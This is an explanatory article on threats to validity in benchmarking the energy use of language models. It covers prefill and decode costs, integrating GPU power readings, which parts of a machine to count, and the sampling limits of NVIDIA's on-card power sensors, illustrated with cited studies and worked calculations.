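# Threats to validity in measuring the energy use of language models

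## How energy benchmarks of language models work, and the ways they can mislead

An energy benchmark of language models measures how much electricity different models use to do the same work. A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. The tester gives every model the same questions or programming problems, records the power the computer draws while the model answers, and ranks the models by energy use, usually alongside a score for correct answers.

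Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared 29 set-ups that solved at least 80% of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours, a 33-fold spread. Part of that spread comes from the hardware rather than the models, because the largest models ran on a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs) and many smaller ones ran on a single GPU. This difference in hardware is a threat to validity, meaning a feature of a study that could make its conclusion wrong or narrower than stated.

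### What happens when a model answers a request

The model works in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results in the GPU's memory, in the key-value cache. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading its parameters and the cache again for every new token. The speed of arithmetic usually limits prefill, while the speed of memory access more often limits decode.

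Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Towards Green AI*, measured prefill and decode separately. They ran ten models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on one NVIDIA A10 GPU, sampled its power ten times a second, and matched the samples to the times at which the model finished each token. Energy use spiked at the first token, which includes prefill, then dropped and slowly rose. When the models wrote functions or explanations, prefill took less than 23% of the energy. When the prompt held 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of code and the answer was limited to ten tokens, prefill took 65 to 84%. In answers of up to 2,000 tokens, CodeLlama-7B used about 20% more energy on the last token than on the first token of decode, probably because the model must take account of all the earlier tokens to produce each new one.

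The time a model takes to answer depends on the length of the prompt and, more often, on the length of the answer, which varies widely between models. When Solovyeva and Castor limited answers to 300 tokens, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B used all 300 on every problem. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning and raised the limit to 2,000, it averaged 1,989 tokens, and its energy use per problem rose from 1,567 to 11,338 joules. Much of the extra text was padding after the finished function.

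Power varies as well. A GPU draws some power when idle and more when it is busier, and how busy it is depends on the phase, the model and the number of requests it handles at once. On small machines, though, power can vary much less than time. In *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that take in images on the NVIDIA Jetson, a compact computer for robots. The board drew between 53 and 66 watts during image processing for all the models, but the fastest model processed image tokens sixteen times as quickly as the slowest. Nearly all of the difference in energy per image token came from time.

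### From power readings to joules

Power, in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. Energy, in joules, is that rate added up over time. A GPU that draws 200 watts for five seconds therefore uses more energy than one that draws 300 watts for two seconds. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 studies and finds that some use the two words interchangeably.

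A benchmark gets from one to the other by reading the power at short intervals, multiplying each reading by the length of its interval, and adding up:

$$E = \sum_i P_i \,\Delta t$$

Suppose a model takes three seconds to answer, and software reads the GPU's power every half second, getting 180, 320, 300, 300, 300 and 200 watts. Multiplying the sum of the readings by 0.5 seconds gives 800 J, or 0.22 Wh at 3,600 joules per watt-hour. If the answer is 160 tokens long, that is 5 J per token. Duan and colleagues measured 943 J, or 0.262 Wh, for a 256-token answer from a model with 12 billion parameters, and calculated that a 50 Wh battery could supply at most 191 such answers.

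Many studies calculate energy by multiplying average power by duration. This shortcut gives the same result when the readings are evenly spaced and cover the whole run, so in the example 266.7 W × 3 s is again 800 J. It goes wrong when readings are missing. If the software stalled and lost the two lowest values, the average would rise to 305 W and the energy to 915 J, which is 14% too high. A plain sum of the four remaining readings would give 610 J, which is 24% too low. *Green AI* (2026), a study of code completion, lists the shortcut among its own threats to validity.

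Energy per token also depends on whether the benchmark counts prefill. In Solovyeva and Castor's test with long prompts and ten-token answers, CodeLlama-7B used 25.8 J per token with prefill included and 7.8 J with decode alone. Both figures are correct, but a figure that includes prefill can't be meaningfully compared with another model's decode-only figure.

A model's energy per token also varies with the task. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen 3 32B, a model that can answer directly or reason in writing first, on a single B200 GPU. Chat answers averaged 627 tokens at 0.151 J each, or 95 J per answer. Answers to hard problems, with reasoning switched on, averaged 7,035 tokens at 0.312 J each, or 2,192 J per answer. These answers were about eleven times as long and used about twice as much energy per token, partly because long answers fill the GPU's memory,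 so it can process fewer requests at once.

### Four kinds of validity

Software engineers run many of these benchmarks, and they usually sort threats to validity into the four kinds described in Wohlin and colleagues' textbook on experiments. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016) defines all four concisely, and each definition is easy to rephrase as a question about energy.

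A benchmark has construct validity if its figure measures energy use. For part of its work, *Green AI* relied on a shared cluster where the researchers lacked the access needed to measure the main processor. They could read only the GPU, so their totals leave out the processor, the main memory and the traffic between them. The totals are sound for GPU energy but underestimate what the computer used.

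Internal validity concerns whether the model or something else caused the measured difference. In the same study, models occasionally failed to complete an answer and skipped the prompt. When prompts were very long, one skip could noticeably reduce the measured time and energy, so a model in 16-bit precision could seem more efficient than its compressed version only because it had done less work. *DeCEAT* (2026), on software testing with language models, lists more ordinary causes, including background processes, variation in how models load, and data left in caches.

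Conclusion validity concerns whether the statistics support the claim. In *Attention to Detail* (2026), Zine, Coignion and colleagues compared settings of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and ran every combination thirty times. Identical runs had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 4.3%. They found that Qwen-32B used about 3% less energy after a change in the low-level code for attention, the step in which each token takes account of earlier ones. A single run of each version could not reliably show this saving, because chance alone would shift the difference by about 6%. Thirty independent runs of each reduce the chance error to about 1%, which is small enough to detect the saving. Repetition does not remove bias, however, because a sensor that reads low does so on every run.

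An energy benchmark can include many runs but few successes. *SWEnergy* (Tripathy, Harshit and Vaidhyanathan, 2025) reports 1,200 runs of software agents, programs that let a model work through a coding task in many steps. Only one of the eight combinations of agent and model solved any tasks, and it averaged two out of fifty. The runs therefore provide plenty of evidence about the energy used in failed attempts but, as the researchers concede, very little about the energy needed to solve a task.

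External validity is whether a result holds in other settings. Zine and colleagues found that FlashAttention-3, one version of the attention code, generally used more energy than the alternatives. But they tested it on A100 GPUs, and its developers designed it for the newer H100, where the ranking may well differ.

Articles in leading journals often classify other kinds of threat as threats to construct validity, according to *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023). Conclusion validity gets the least attention, at least in one neighbouring field. *Controlled Experiments with Student Participants in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of software experiments with students, found it discussed in 64% of reports, compared with about 90% for internal and for external validity.

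### Two studies, two ways of measuring

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering*, asked how much energy a developer should expect to use when running a model on local hardware. They tested eleven open models of 1 to 34 billion parameters, six specialised in code and five general, on all 164 programming problems in HumanEval+ and 150 from MBPP+.

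The study ran each model on the problems with six prompting strategies. The simplest asks directly for the code. Chain-of-thought asks for reasoning first, and self-consistency collects five reasoned solutions and keeps the most common. Program-of-thought adds a check of the code's syntax, least-to-most splits the problem into smaller ones, and ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and calling a checking tool. All the models ran in Ollama, a program for running models locally. CodeCarbon, a Python library, estimated the combined energy use of the CPU, GPU and memory.

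The researchers compared models and strategies on a machine in Alberta with an A100 GPU. They repeated the work on a machine in Ontario with an L40S to see the effect of hardware and of the local electricity supply. After the first comparison they dropped three of the smallest models, two for malformed output and Qwen3:1.7B for using an extreme number of tokens, so the results on prompting cover eight models.

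The study's main finding is that accuracy does not closely track energy use. Chain-of-thought solved 63.9% of problems at 0.37 Wh each, while self-consistency used almost five times as much energy, 1.81 Wh, to solve 65.8%. Model size was also a poor predictor of energy use. Gemma3:27B caused about four times the emissions of the larger CodeLlama:34B on the same machine. Running time correlated with energy at 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the problem collection, while token counts correlated at only 0.59 to 0.63. On MBPP+ with chain-of-thought, the Ontario machine used more than twice as much energy as the Alberta one for nearly the same accuracy.

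Yang and Armour worked at a different scale and had a different user in mind, an operator whose hardware is always busy. They tested 86 checkpoints (released sets of model parameters) from eleven families, ranging from 0.8 to 400 billion parameters. Half were dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and half were mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction.

The unit of analysis was the serving configuration, and there were 134 in total. A model that can answer with or without written reasoning counted as two, since the same parameters do very different amounts of work in each mode. Seven benchmarks covered instruction following, general knowledge, science, two levels of mathematics, coding and software tool use. The six platforms ranged from a consumer graphics card to an eight-GPU server.

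They served everything with vLLM under saturation, sending 1.5 times as many requests as the software would admit at once so that some were always queued. They integrated each GPU's power over time, excluded the rest of the computer from the main figure, and discarded the first 10% and last 15% of every run, when the hardware was filling up or emptying. Only 21 of the 82 configurations in the main comparison were efficient, meaning that no other configuration scored at least as well with less energy. The others used a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as a better choice.

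To test how much chance could have affected that list, they recomputed it 2,000 times, resampling the scores and shifting the energies by 7%, the typical difference between repeat runs. Eighteen of the 21 kept their place in at least 85% of the recomputed lists. The other three were near-ties.

The energy figures from these two studies are not comparable. Al Mamun and Uddin include the processor and memory, which Yang and Armour's main figures leave out. The studies also differ in their tasks, serving software and machine load.

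### The threats that Al Mamun and Uddin name

Under internal validity, Al Mamun and Uddin write that background processes and hardware fluctuations may have slightly affected their power readings and inference times. They add that the uneven performance of individual models, such as CodeLlama:34B, may have skewed the figures for the whole code-specialised group. This matters because they also report no conclusive advantage for specialised models over general ones. The CodeLlama problem arguably belongs under conclusion validity, which their list omits, because it concerns what an average over six very different models can support.

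They list the limited set of models, tasks and settings as a threat to external validity, and warn that other architectures, cloud services or machines with several GPUs could give different results. As a threat to construct validity, they cite CodeCarbon's fixed values for the carbon intensity of the electricity grid, which overstate emissions in Alberta. They estimate that live data for 2026 would cut the reported emissions by about 31%. This error doesn't affect the energy measurements, and within one region it scales every model's emissions by the same factor, so the ranking of models stays the same.

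The discussion below begins with which parts of the computer to count and how far to trust the GPU's own power sensor, because these decide what the measured joules refer to. It then covers disturbances of the machine, the choice of models and settings, averaging over groups, and applying results to other hardware and to the cloud.

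## Deciding which parts of the machine to count

A GPU depends on other parts of the computer. A central processor (CPU) sends it requests, fans cool it, and a power supply converts mains electricity to the low voltages the chips use, losing some of it as heat. In a data centre, a cooling plant carries the heat out of the building. Anyone running an energy benchmark has to decide which of these parts to count, and the counted parts make up the measurement boundary.

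Two careful measurements of a model's energy use can differ widely because they count different parts of the machine. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites two published approaches whose estimates of energy per prompt for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, differ by a factor of six. The approaches also differed in other assumptions, so the choice of what to count explains only some of that gap.

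### Which instrument reads which boundary

| Boundary | What it takes in | Usual instrument | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | The graphics chip and, on a separate card, its memory | NVML or nvidia-smi | An account on the machine |
| Processor and memory | The CPU and sometimes main memory | RAPL | Usually administrator rights |
| Chip package | CPU, GPU and shared memory on a combined chip | The chip's own counters | Software on the machine |
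| Whole server | All of the above plus fans, drives, motherboard and power supply | IPMI, or a meter at the wall | An administrator's help, or physical access |
| Data centre | All servers plus cooling and power distribution | The building's electricity meters | The operator's help |

NVML is NVIDIA's software interface for reading the power sensor on its GPUs, and nvidia-smi is the command-line tool built on it. Both work on a rented cloud machine as well as on a desktop, which helps explain why so many studies stop at the GPU. (The accuracy of the sensor is a separate problem.)

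RAPL is a set of energy counters in the processor. Its figures come partly from a calibrated model of the chip, as *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) explains. RAPL reports main memory separately, so a study can leave it out. On ordinary PCs, the agent benchmark in *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) counts the processor's energy but not the memory's.

Some newer chips, such as NVIDIA's GB10 (used in the DGX Spark desktop computer) and GH200 (a server chip), combine the processor and GPU in one package. The package's energy reading already includes the GPU, so adding the GPU's own reading counts it twice. *Energy per Successful Goal* avoids this on the GB10 by reporting only the package's energy. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) argues that the GB10 cannot attribute energy to individual programs, so the total also includes energy used by other programs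 running on the chip.

To measure the whole server, an administrator can use an interface called IPMI to query the management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that monitors the power supplies. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato, 2026) cites comparisons with external meters that found errors of about 5% in these readings, depending on the vendor. A meter between the plug and the socket avoids these errors, but someone has to install it in person.

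At the level of the building, the usual measure is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total facility power}}{\text{power of the computing equipment}}$$

A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and power distribution add 20% to the energy the computers use. Google reports an average of 1.09 across its data centres. At the research data centre in Trieste that Pasianotto and colleagues monitored for 28 days, PUE varied between 1.25 and 1.60 with the outside temperature. The same job could therefore use up to 28% more energy at one time than at another.

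### How much a narrow boundary leaves out

Checking a software estimate against a wall meter is cheap. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) plugged a workstation with an RTX 4090 GPU into a plug-in meter, a type that can cost less than €10. A camera photographed the meter's display at the start and end of each run, and software read the digits. Fischer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for fifteen minutes each, and averaged three runs.

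The first estimate came from CodeCarbon, which uses readings from NVML and RAPL. It was consistently 20–30% below the wall meter reading because it did not measure the power supply, cooling or peripherals. The second estimate multiplied running time by a fixed wattage, which was 300 W for GPU runs. Its errors ranged from −40% to +40%, with overestimates for small models and underestimates for large ones. The highest power draw at the wall was 534 W, for the 24-billion-parameter Magistral.

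Energy estimates that assume a fixed wattage are proportional to running time, so ranking models by them is the same as ranking models by speed. CodeCarbon's readings did follow the differences between models, but the fraction of energy they miss varies slightly. If CodeCarbon reads 20% low for one model and 30% low for another, two models with equal readings differ by 14% in actual energy use. A gap in readings smaller than that is weak evidence that one model uses less energy.

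Fischer tested a single workstation, so other studies can't simply apply 20–30% as a correction. The result still suggests that studies that count the same parts of the machine underestimate energy use by some amount. Al Mamun and Uddin used CodeCarbon for their totals. So did Astekin, Tun and colleagues, who ran software tasks on a workstation and two servers for *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026). This error is far too small to overturn their main result, that systems of four cooperating agents used 6.36 times as much energy on average as a single query.

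Researchers still use fixed wattages to estimate the energy use of commercial services, because outsiders cannot measure the hardware's power draw. *Token Arena* (2026) assigns an H100 GPU its rated 700 W and applies default PUE values of 1.10 to 1.30. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that estimates based on rated power were up to 4.1 times too high compared with measurements, because GPUs rarely draw their maximum power while generating text.

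Servers have more hardware outside the GPU than workstations do. Luo, Li and colleagues (*Where Does the Energy Go?*, 2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a server with two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and read NVML, RAPL and IPMI together. While the model worked as a coding agent, the server drew 1,406 W on average. The GPUs used 785 W, the two processors 333 W and the memory 14 W. The remaining 274 W went to fans, conversion losses and smaller parts. The researchers estimated that the fans used about half of that remainder.

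Across coding, mathematics and chat, the GPU readings missed 41–45% of the server's energy. The share varied little because the other parts drew about the same power at any load. The processors, for example, used about 340 W whether the server received one chat request per second or sixteen. On one machine, a GPU total can therefore be a fair guide to the server total, but it is a poorer guide to the stages of an agent's work. When the agent ran shell commands or tests, GPU power fell from about 800 W to 150 W while the processors stayed busy. Luo and colleagues had no external meter, so their server totals include any error in the IPMI readings.

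Pasianotto and colleagues went out to the building. They served three models on a node with eight H100 GPUs, using 2, 4 or 8 of them, while 20 simulated users sent prompts for 15 minutes. They split the energy as follows:

$$E_{\text{server}} = E_{\text{busy GPUs}} + E_{\text{idle GPUs}} + E_{\text{CPU}} + E_{\text{other}}$$

$$E_{\text{facility}} = \text{PUE} \times E_{\text{server}}$$

IPMI supplies the total for the server, $E_{\text{server}}$, and RAPL and NVML supply the processor and GPU terms. $E_{\text{other}}$ is what remains: fans, the links between the GPUs, drives, the motherboard and a terabyte of memory. The PUE is the value at the time of the run, which was between 1.35 and 1.41. These are some of their results, in watt-hours per 1,000 generated tokens:

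| Model and GPUs in use | Facility | Server | Other | CPU | Busy GPUs | Idle GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, 2 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 8 | 1.07 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, 2 | 1.20 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Llama-4-Scout, 4 | 1.21 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, 8 | 1.77 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0 |

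The busy GPUs used 30–58% of the server's energy, and the "other" parts used 31–40%. Counting only the busy GPUs understated the facility total by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

The upper end of that range comes from Llama-4-Scout running on two GPUs of an eight-GPU server. The researchers attributed the energy of the six idle GPUs, and of all the server's fans and processors, to this one model. If other models had been using the idle GPUs, they would have accounted for part of that energy. With all eight GPUs in use, the factor was 2.4 to 2.5. How to attribute the energy of idle capacity is a separate problem for shared services.

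Elsworth and colleagues measured power at the power supplies of the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant in production, included idle reserve machines, and multiplied by PUE. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, of which AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02 and data-centre overhead 0.02. These figures exclude external networks, users' devices and model training. The researchers calculated the median in an unusual way, by ranking the models by average energy per prompt, finding the model that served the middle prompt, and reporting that model's average.

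They also calculated a narrow figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the active AI chips, and they describe the full figure as 2.4 times higher. But the narrow figure also uses data from only the 10% most efficient data centres, to imitate a benchmark on busy hardware. Across all the data centres the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, so the wider boundary alone raises the figure by a factor of 1.72.

Published multipliers for estimating total energy from a GPU reading disagree. Luo and colleagues' data imply 1.7 to 1.8, excluding building cooling. The AI Energy Score, a public rating scheme, suggests adding 30% for the rest of the server and using a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, which gives 1.56. *MIT Technology Review* doubled the GPU energy. In *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025), a simple regression from NVML readings to total energy was wrong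 by 28.5% on average for Llama 70B and by 44.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. A multiplier measured on the same machine under a similar load is much safer than a borrowed one.

### When the boundary changes who wins

Counting the parts outside the GPU can change how models rank on energy use, because those parts draw power for the whole run and slower models run for longer.

Suppose model A draws 300 W of GPU power for 10 seconds and model B draws 200 W for 14 seconds on the same problem. B uses less GPU energy, 2,800 J against 3,000 J. But if the rest of the computer draws a steady 150 W, the whole machine uses 450 W for 10 seconds with A, or 4,500 J, and 350 W for 14 seconds with B, or 4,900 J, so A uses less energy in total.

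The power at which the order flips is the difference in GPU energy divided by the difference in time:

$$P_{\text{rest}} = \frac{E_A - E_B}{t_B - t_A} = \frac{3000 - 2800}{14 - 10} = 50 \text{ W}$$

A uses less energy in total if the parts outside the GPU draw more than 50 W, and in Luo and colleagues' server they drew more than 600 W. Counting those parts can reverse the ranking only when one model uses less GPU energy but takes longer. Researchers who can measure only the GPU should therefore also report running times, so that readers can calculate total energy use on their own machines.

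Applying the same PUE to both models does not change which one uses less energy, but applying different PUEs can. If the tester ran A on a hot afternoon at a PUE of 1.60 and B on a cool night at 1.25, A would come to 7,200 J and B to 6,125 J, and B would again appear more efficient. This is a good reason to compare models at the server level and apply one PUE afterwards.

In the Trieste data, Llama-4-Scout on four GPUs used less energy per 1,000 tokens than GPT-OSS-120B on eight when only the busy GPUs are counted (0.36 Wh against 0.42), but more when the whole facility is counted (1.21 Wh against 1.07). It generated about 1,050 tokens per second against 1,490, so each token accounted for more of the server's steady power draw. Llama-4-Scout also used more at server level with idle GPUs excluded (0.81 Wh against 0.77), although that gap is small.

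The choice of which parts to count can also change the size of the measured difference between two setups. Moving GPT-OSS-120B from two GPUs to eight barely increased its speed and multiplied the energy used by the busy GPUs by 2.3. The energy used by the whole server rose by a factor of only 1.3, partly because the six extra GPUs were already drawing power while idle in the two-GPU setup.

Comparisons between machines are more fragile, since the same term can cover different parts of each machine. Yang and Armour ran the same models on a GB10 and on an RTX PRO 6000, a separate graphics card. The GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000 by GPU readings, but 1.03 times as much by the reading for the GB10's whole package. The package drew a steady 34 W or so beyond the GPU's power. The GPU accounted for only 59% of the package's energy, the CPU cores for 10%, and the rest of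 the package, including the memory, for 31%.

Neither figure counts the same parts of both machines. The RTX PRO 6000's sensor covers the whole card, including its memory. The GB10's GPU reading leaves out memory, which favours the GB10. Its package reading includes memory but also the processor, while the RTX PRO 6000 figure leaves out the host computer's processor, which favours the RTX PRO 6000. The readings omit power-supply losses, fans and storage on both machines. Only a wall meter on each machine would allow a fair comparison.

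The GH200 was less sensitive to this choice. Its GPU reading already includes the fast memory next to the GPU, and counting the whole module raised its energy use only from 0.64 to 0.73 times that of the RTX PRO 6000. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, the measurement boundary differs between the PC, the GB10 and an Apple computer, so the study compares joules only within one machine and uses ratios calculated on each machine to compare between them.

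### The case for the GPU and the case for the wall

Chung, Liu and colleagues choose to measure only the GPU, for three reasons. GPUs take the largest share of the power, 50–70% of what data centres provision for this work. A given GPU model also varies little from one system to the next, while processors, memory and background software differ, so a result for an H100 is useful to anyone who has one. Software can also read the GPU's power use without physical access, so people can repeat the test on rented machines.

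The weakest reason for counting only the GPUs is that they use the most energy. They used 55–59% of the server's energy in Luo and colleagues' tests, so counting them alone would have missed 41–45%. Portability is a stronger reason. A wall reading combines the model's demands with the efficiency of one particular server, and a reader whose server has different fans and processors can't separate the two.

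Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) argue in *MLPerf Power* that the power of a single component gives a misleading picture of the whole system, because different parts work at different stages. The power rules of MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite for machine learning, require measurement of the full system.

For most inference tests, a power analyser approved by SPEC, a standards body for computer benchmarks, is connected to the machine's power line. A second computer synchronises its clock with the machine's, then controls the analyser and starts the workload. A first run finds the highest current and voltage, and the tester fixes the analyser's range to match, which makes later readings more accurate. Runs shorter than 60 seconds repeat until they reach that length.

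This is the most trustworthy of the methods described here, but few people can use it because, as Chung, Liu and colleagues object, someone has to install the analyser. It is also impractical for training clusters with thousands of GPUs, so MLPerf accepts readings from those clusters' server management controllers and, where necessary, estimates for their network switches.

Even the full-system boundary leaves out separate storage servers and external cooling. It includes an air-cooled server's fans, but a liquid-cooled server shifts part of its cooling to the building and can look more efficient than it is. MLPerf rejects PUE as a remedy because PUE describes the building rather than the machine and the organisers cannot verify the values participants would report.

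The two methods suit different purposes. GPU energy, together with running time, works for comparing models on one type of GPU, which is how Yang and Armour mainly use it. A developer who wants to know how much a model adds to the electricity bill, the question Al Mamun and Uddin set out to answer, needs to measure energy at the wall. A company reporting the footprint of a service needs to multiply the wall reading by its building's PUE and add the energy used by machines it keeps idle in reserve.

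## Reading power from the GPU's own sensor

Most of the energy figures above come from a sensor on the graphics card. Its readings can be a few per cent too high or too low. They can also give the right power for the wrong moment, which matters little in a run of several minutes but can miss most of the energy in a run of less than a second.

### From the sensor to the software

On most modern NVIDIA cards, the supply current passes through a resistor with a very small, known resistance. A chip measures the voltage across the resistor, which gives the current, and current times supply voltage gives the power. The card processes these measurements and makes the result available through NVML and nvidia-smi.

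Three properties of the sensor's power readings matter to a tester. The update period is the time between new values. The averaging window is the time each value covers. The delay is how long the readings take to reflect a change in actual power.

NVIDIA documents these properties only partly, so Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, worked them out by experiment. They tested more than 70 GPUs across over 25 models, going back to the first generation with power readings. They had physical access to about 20 of the cards, so they could also measure these with an external meter that sat between the power supply and the card and logged the card's power 5,000 times a second.

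Their test program switched the GPU between busy and idle at regular intervals while nvidia-smi took readings. To find the update period, they timed how long each reading stayed the same, which was 20 milliseconds on a V100 and 101 on an A100. To find the averaging window, they made each busy-idle cycle as long as the update period. Readings that average over the whole period should then stay constant, halfway between busy and idle power, as they did on an RTX 3090. On the A100 the readings rose and fell, so each one had to cover only part of the period. They simulated the readings that windows of different lengths would produce, and a 25-millisecond window best matched the A100's readings.

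The results depend on the card, on its driver (the software that connects it to the operating system) and on the option the tester chooses in nvidia-smi:

| GPU | Option | New value every | Each value covers the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, P100 | Default | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| RTX 2080 Ti | Default | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | Default | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| RTX 3090, RTX 4090, A10 | Default | 100 ms | 1 s (100 ms with driver 530) |
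| RTX 3090, RTX 4090, A10 | Instant | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| H100 | Default or average | 100 ms | 1 s |
| H100 | Instant | 100 ms | 25 ms |

On the RTX 3090, the default command returned power averaged over one second until driver 530 in 2023, which shortened the window to 100 milliseconds. Later drivers went back to one second. The same script on the same card can therefore give different results after a driver update.

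Readings from the same script can also cover different lengths of time on different cards. In *The Cost of AI-Assisted Coding*, Alizadeh, Belchev and colleagues (2026) used the same method to read an A100 and a laptop RTX 3070 ten times a second. If the cards behaved like those in the sensor study, each A100 reading covered 25 milliseconds and each RTX 3070 reading probably covered a full second.

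On the GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU, the power-reading options also differ in which parts they measure. When Yang and colleagues kept only the CPU busy, the "instant" reading rose, so it includes the CPU and presumably its memory. They tested nothing newer than the H100 and GH200 generation, and newer cards may behave differently again.

### Short answers and the one-second average

Suppose a GPU idles at 60 W and then draws 300 W for the 0.4 seconds it takes to answer a question. The answer uses 120 J. If each reading is the average of the previous second, then after $t$ seconds of work it combines $t$ seconds at 300 W with $1-t$ seconds at 60 W:

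$$R(t) = 300t + 60(1-t) = 60 + 240t$$

The reading climbs from 60 W to only 156 W by the end of the answer. Adding it up over the 0.4 seconds gives

$$\int_0^{0.4} (60 + 240t)\,dt = 24 + 19.2 \approx 43 \text{ J}$$

which is 36% of the energy used.

The readings after the answer include the missing energy. They stay at 156 W for another 0.6 seconds and return to 60 W at 1.4 seconds. A tester who records until then measures 180 J, and subtracting 60 J for the extra second of idling gives the correct 120 J. This works only if the GPU returns to idle power immediately, and real cards often don't. In *Verified Instruction-Level Energy Consumption Measurement for NVIDIA GPUs* (Arafa, ElWazir et al., 2020), a TITAN V took about 20 seconds to settle back to its idle power after running a program for 0.28 seconds.

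For any answer longer than a second, the shortfall in this example stays at 120 J. A two-second answer uses 600 J but the tester records 480 J, which is 20% too low, while the reading for a one-minute run is only 0.7% too low. The error favours fast models because the sensor misses a larger share of the energy in short answers. A model that takes 0.4 seconds would seem to use one eleventh of the energy of a model that takes two seconds at the same power, when the true figure is one fifth.

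The error can also go the other way. If one model starts right after another, the first second of readings still includes the previous model's power.

### Gaps in the A100's readings

The A100's sensor gives a new reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covers only the last 25, so the sensor misses 75% of the running time. Yang and colleagues ran an identical 325-millisecond program four times on an A100, and the readings ranged from 80 to 200 W. The sampling cycle starts when the machine boots, and users can't synchronise a program with it.

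A burst of work can fall entirely in a gap between readings. If processing a short prompt takes 40 milliseconds and starts at a random point in the cycle, there is a 35% chance that no reading covers any of it. When a reading does cover part of the burst, the tester may apply the measured power to the full 100 milliseconds. Over many runs with random starting points, these errors average out.

Sampling errors do not average out if the program repeats in step with the sensor. A model that generates exactly 20 tokens per second repeats its work every 50 milliseconds, so every reading would cover the same half of the cycle, however long the run. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes this effect, called aliasing, on AMD hardware too. Real generation speeds drift, so an exact match is unlikely to last, but the readings can still rise and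 fall slowly when the program and sensor are nearly in step.

### The cumulative energy counter

Some cards also keep a running total of the energy they have used, so a tester can subtract the total before a run from the total after it instead of adding up power readings. According to *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025), the total starts at the last driver reload and includes the card's memory, and its accuracy varies between GPU generations.

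Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, used the counter on the H100 and H200 because one-second power averages are too coarse to measure short runs. They kept ordinary power readings only as a rough check.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the GPU's energy counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of training methods, treats the counter as exact for its purpose. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), on making GPU programs faster, warns that simple use of the counter is unreliable on the A100 and H100 because the sensor covers only about a quarter of the running time. That warning relies on a study by Yang and colleagues, which tested power readings rather than the counter. If the counter adds up the same partial samples, its totals for short runs will scatter in the same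 way. A tester can check this by running one short program many times with random pauses and comparing the totals.

*Minibatch persistency* reports that data-centre cards have an energy counter and that workstation and consumer cards lack one. The researchers found the counter on their university's Blackwell server cards only by querying NVML directly, because nvidia-smi's list of available fields indicated that there was none. They label each energy figure with the method that produced it, and they never accept a zero as a measurement, because a counter that silently returned zero would have made the training method they were testing look far more efficient than it was.

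### Adding up the readings

Without a counter, the tester has to calculate energy from separate power readings. Many studies multiply average power by running time instead of adding up the energy interval by interval. *Green AI* compared the two calculations on one set of Java problems and found an average difference of 0.46% and a maximum of 2.3%. Each run lasted several minutes and had ten readings a second, so the shortcut was unlikely to cause a large error. Both calculations also used the same readings, so the comparison could not reveal errors in the sensor.

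A worse shortcut is to take one power reading at the end and multiply it by the running time. Arafa and colleagues found that PAPI, a general tool for measuring program performance, did this. Their preferred method also multiplies power by running time, but it uses the average of readings taken throughout the program, between its exact start and end.

Alizadeh and colleagues chose ten readings a second because faster polling slowed the machine. On most recent cards, faster polling would add little information, since the sensor's value updates only every 100 milliseconds.

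CodeCarbon, the library that Al Mamun and Uddin used, takes a measurement every 15 seconds by default. If each measurement is a single power reading, a two-minute run gives only eight readings. Suppose the GPU spends half its time at 300 W and half at 80 W, and the readings come at random times. The average of eight readings would typically be off by about 39 W, or 20% of the true 190 W. The interval matters much less if the software reads an energy counter instead, because the counter keeps running between readings. It still matters for quantities that the software must estimate. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, had no access to the CPU's energy counters, so CodeCarbon estimated the CPU's energy from its rated power and how busy it was.

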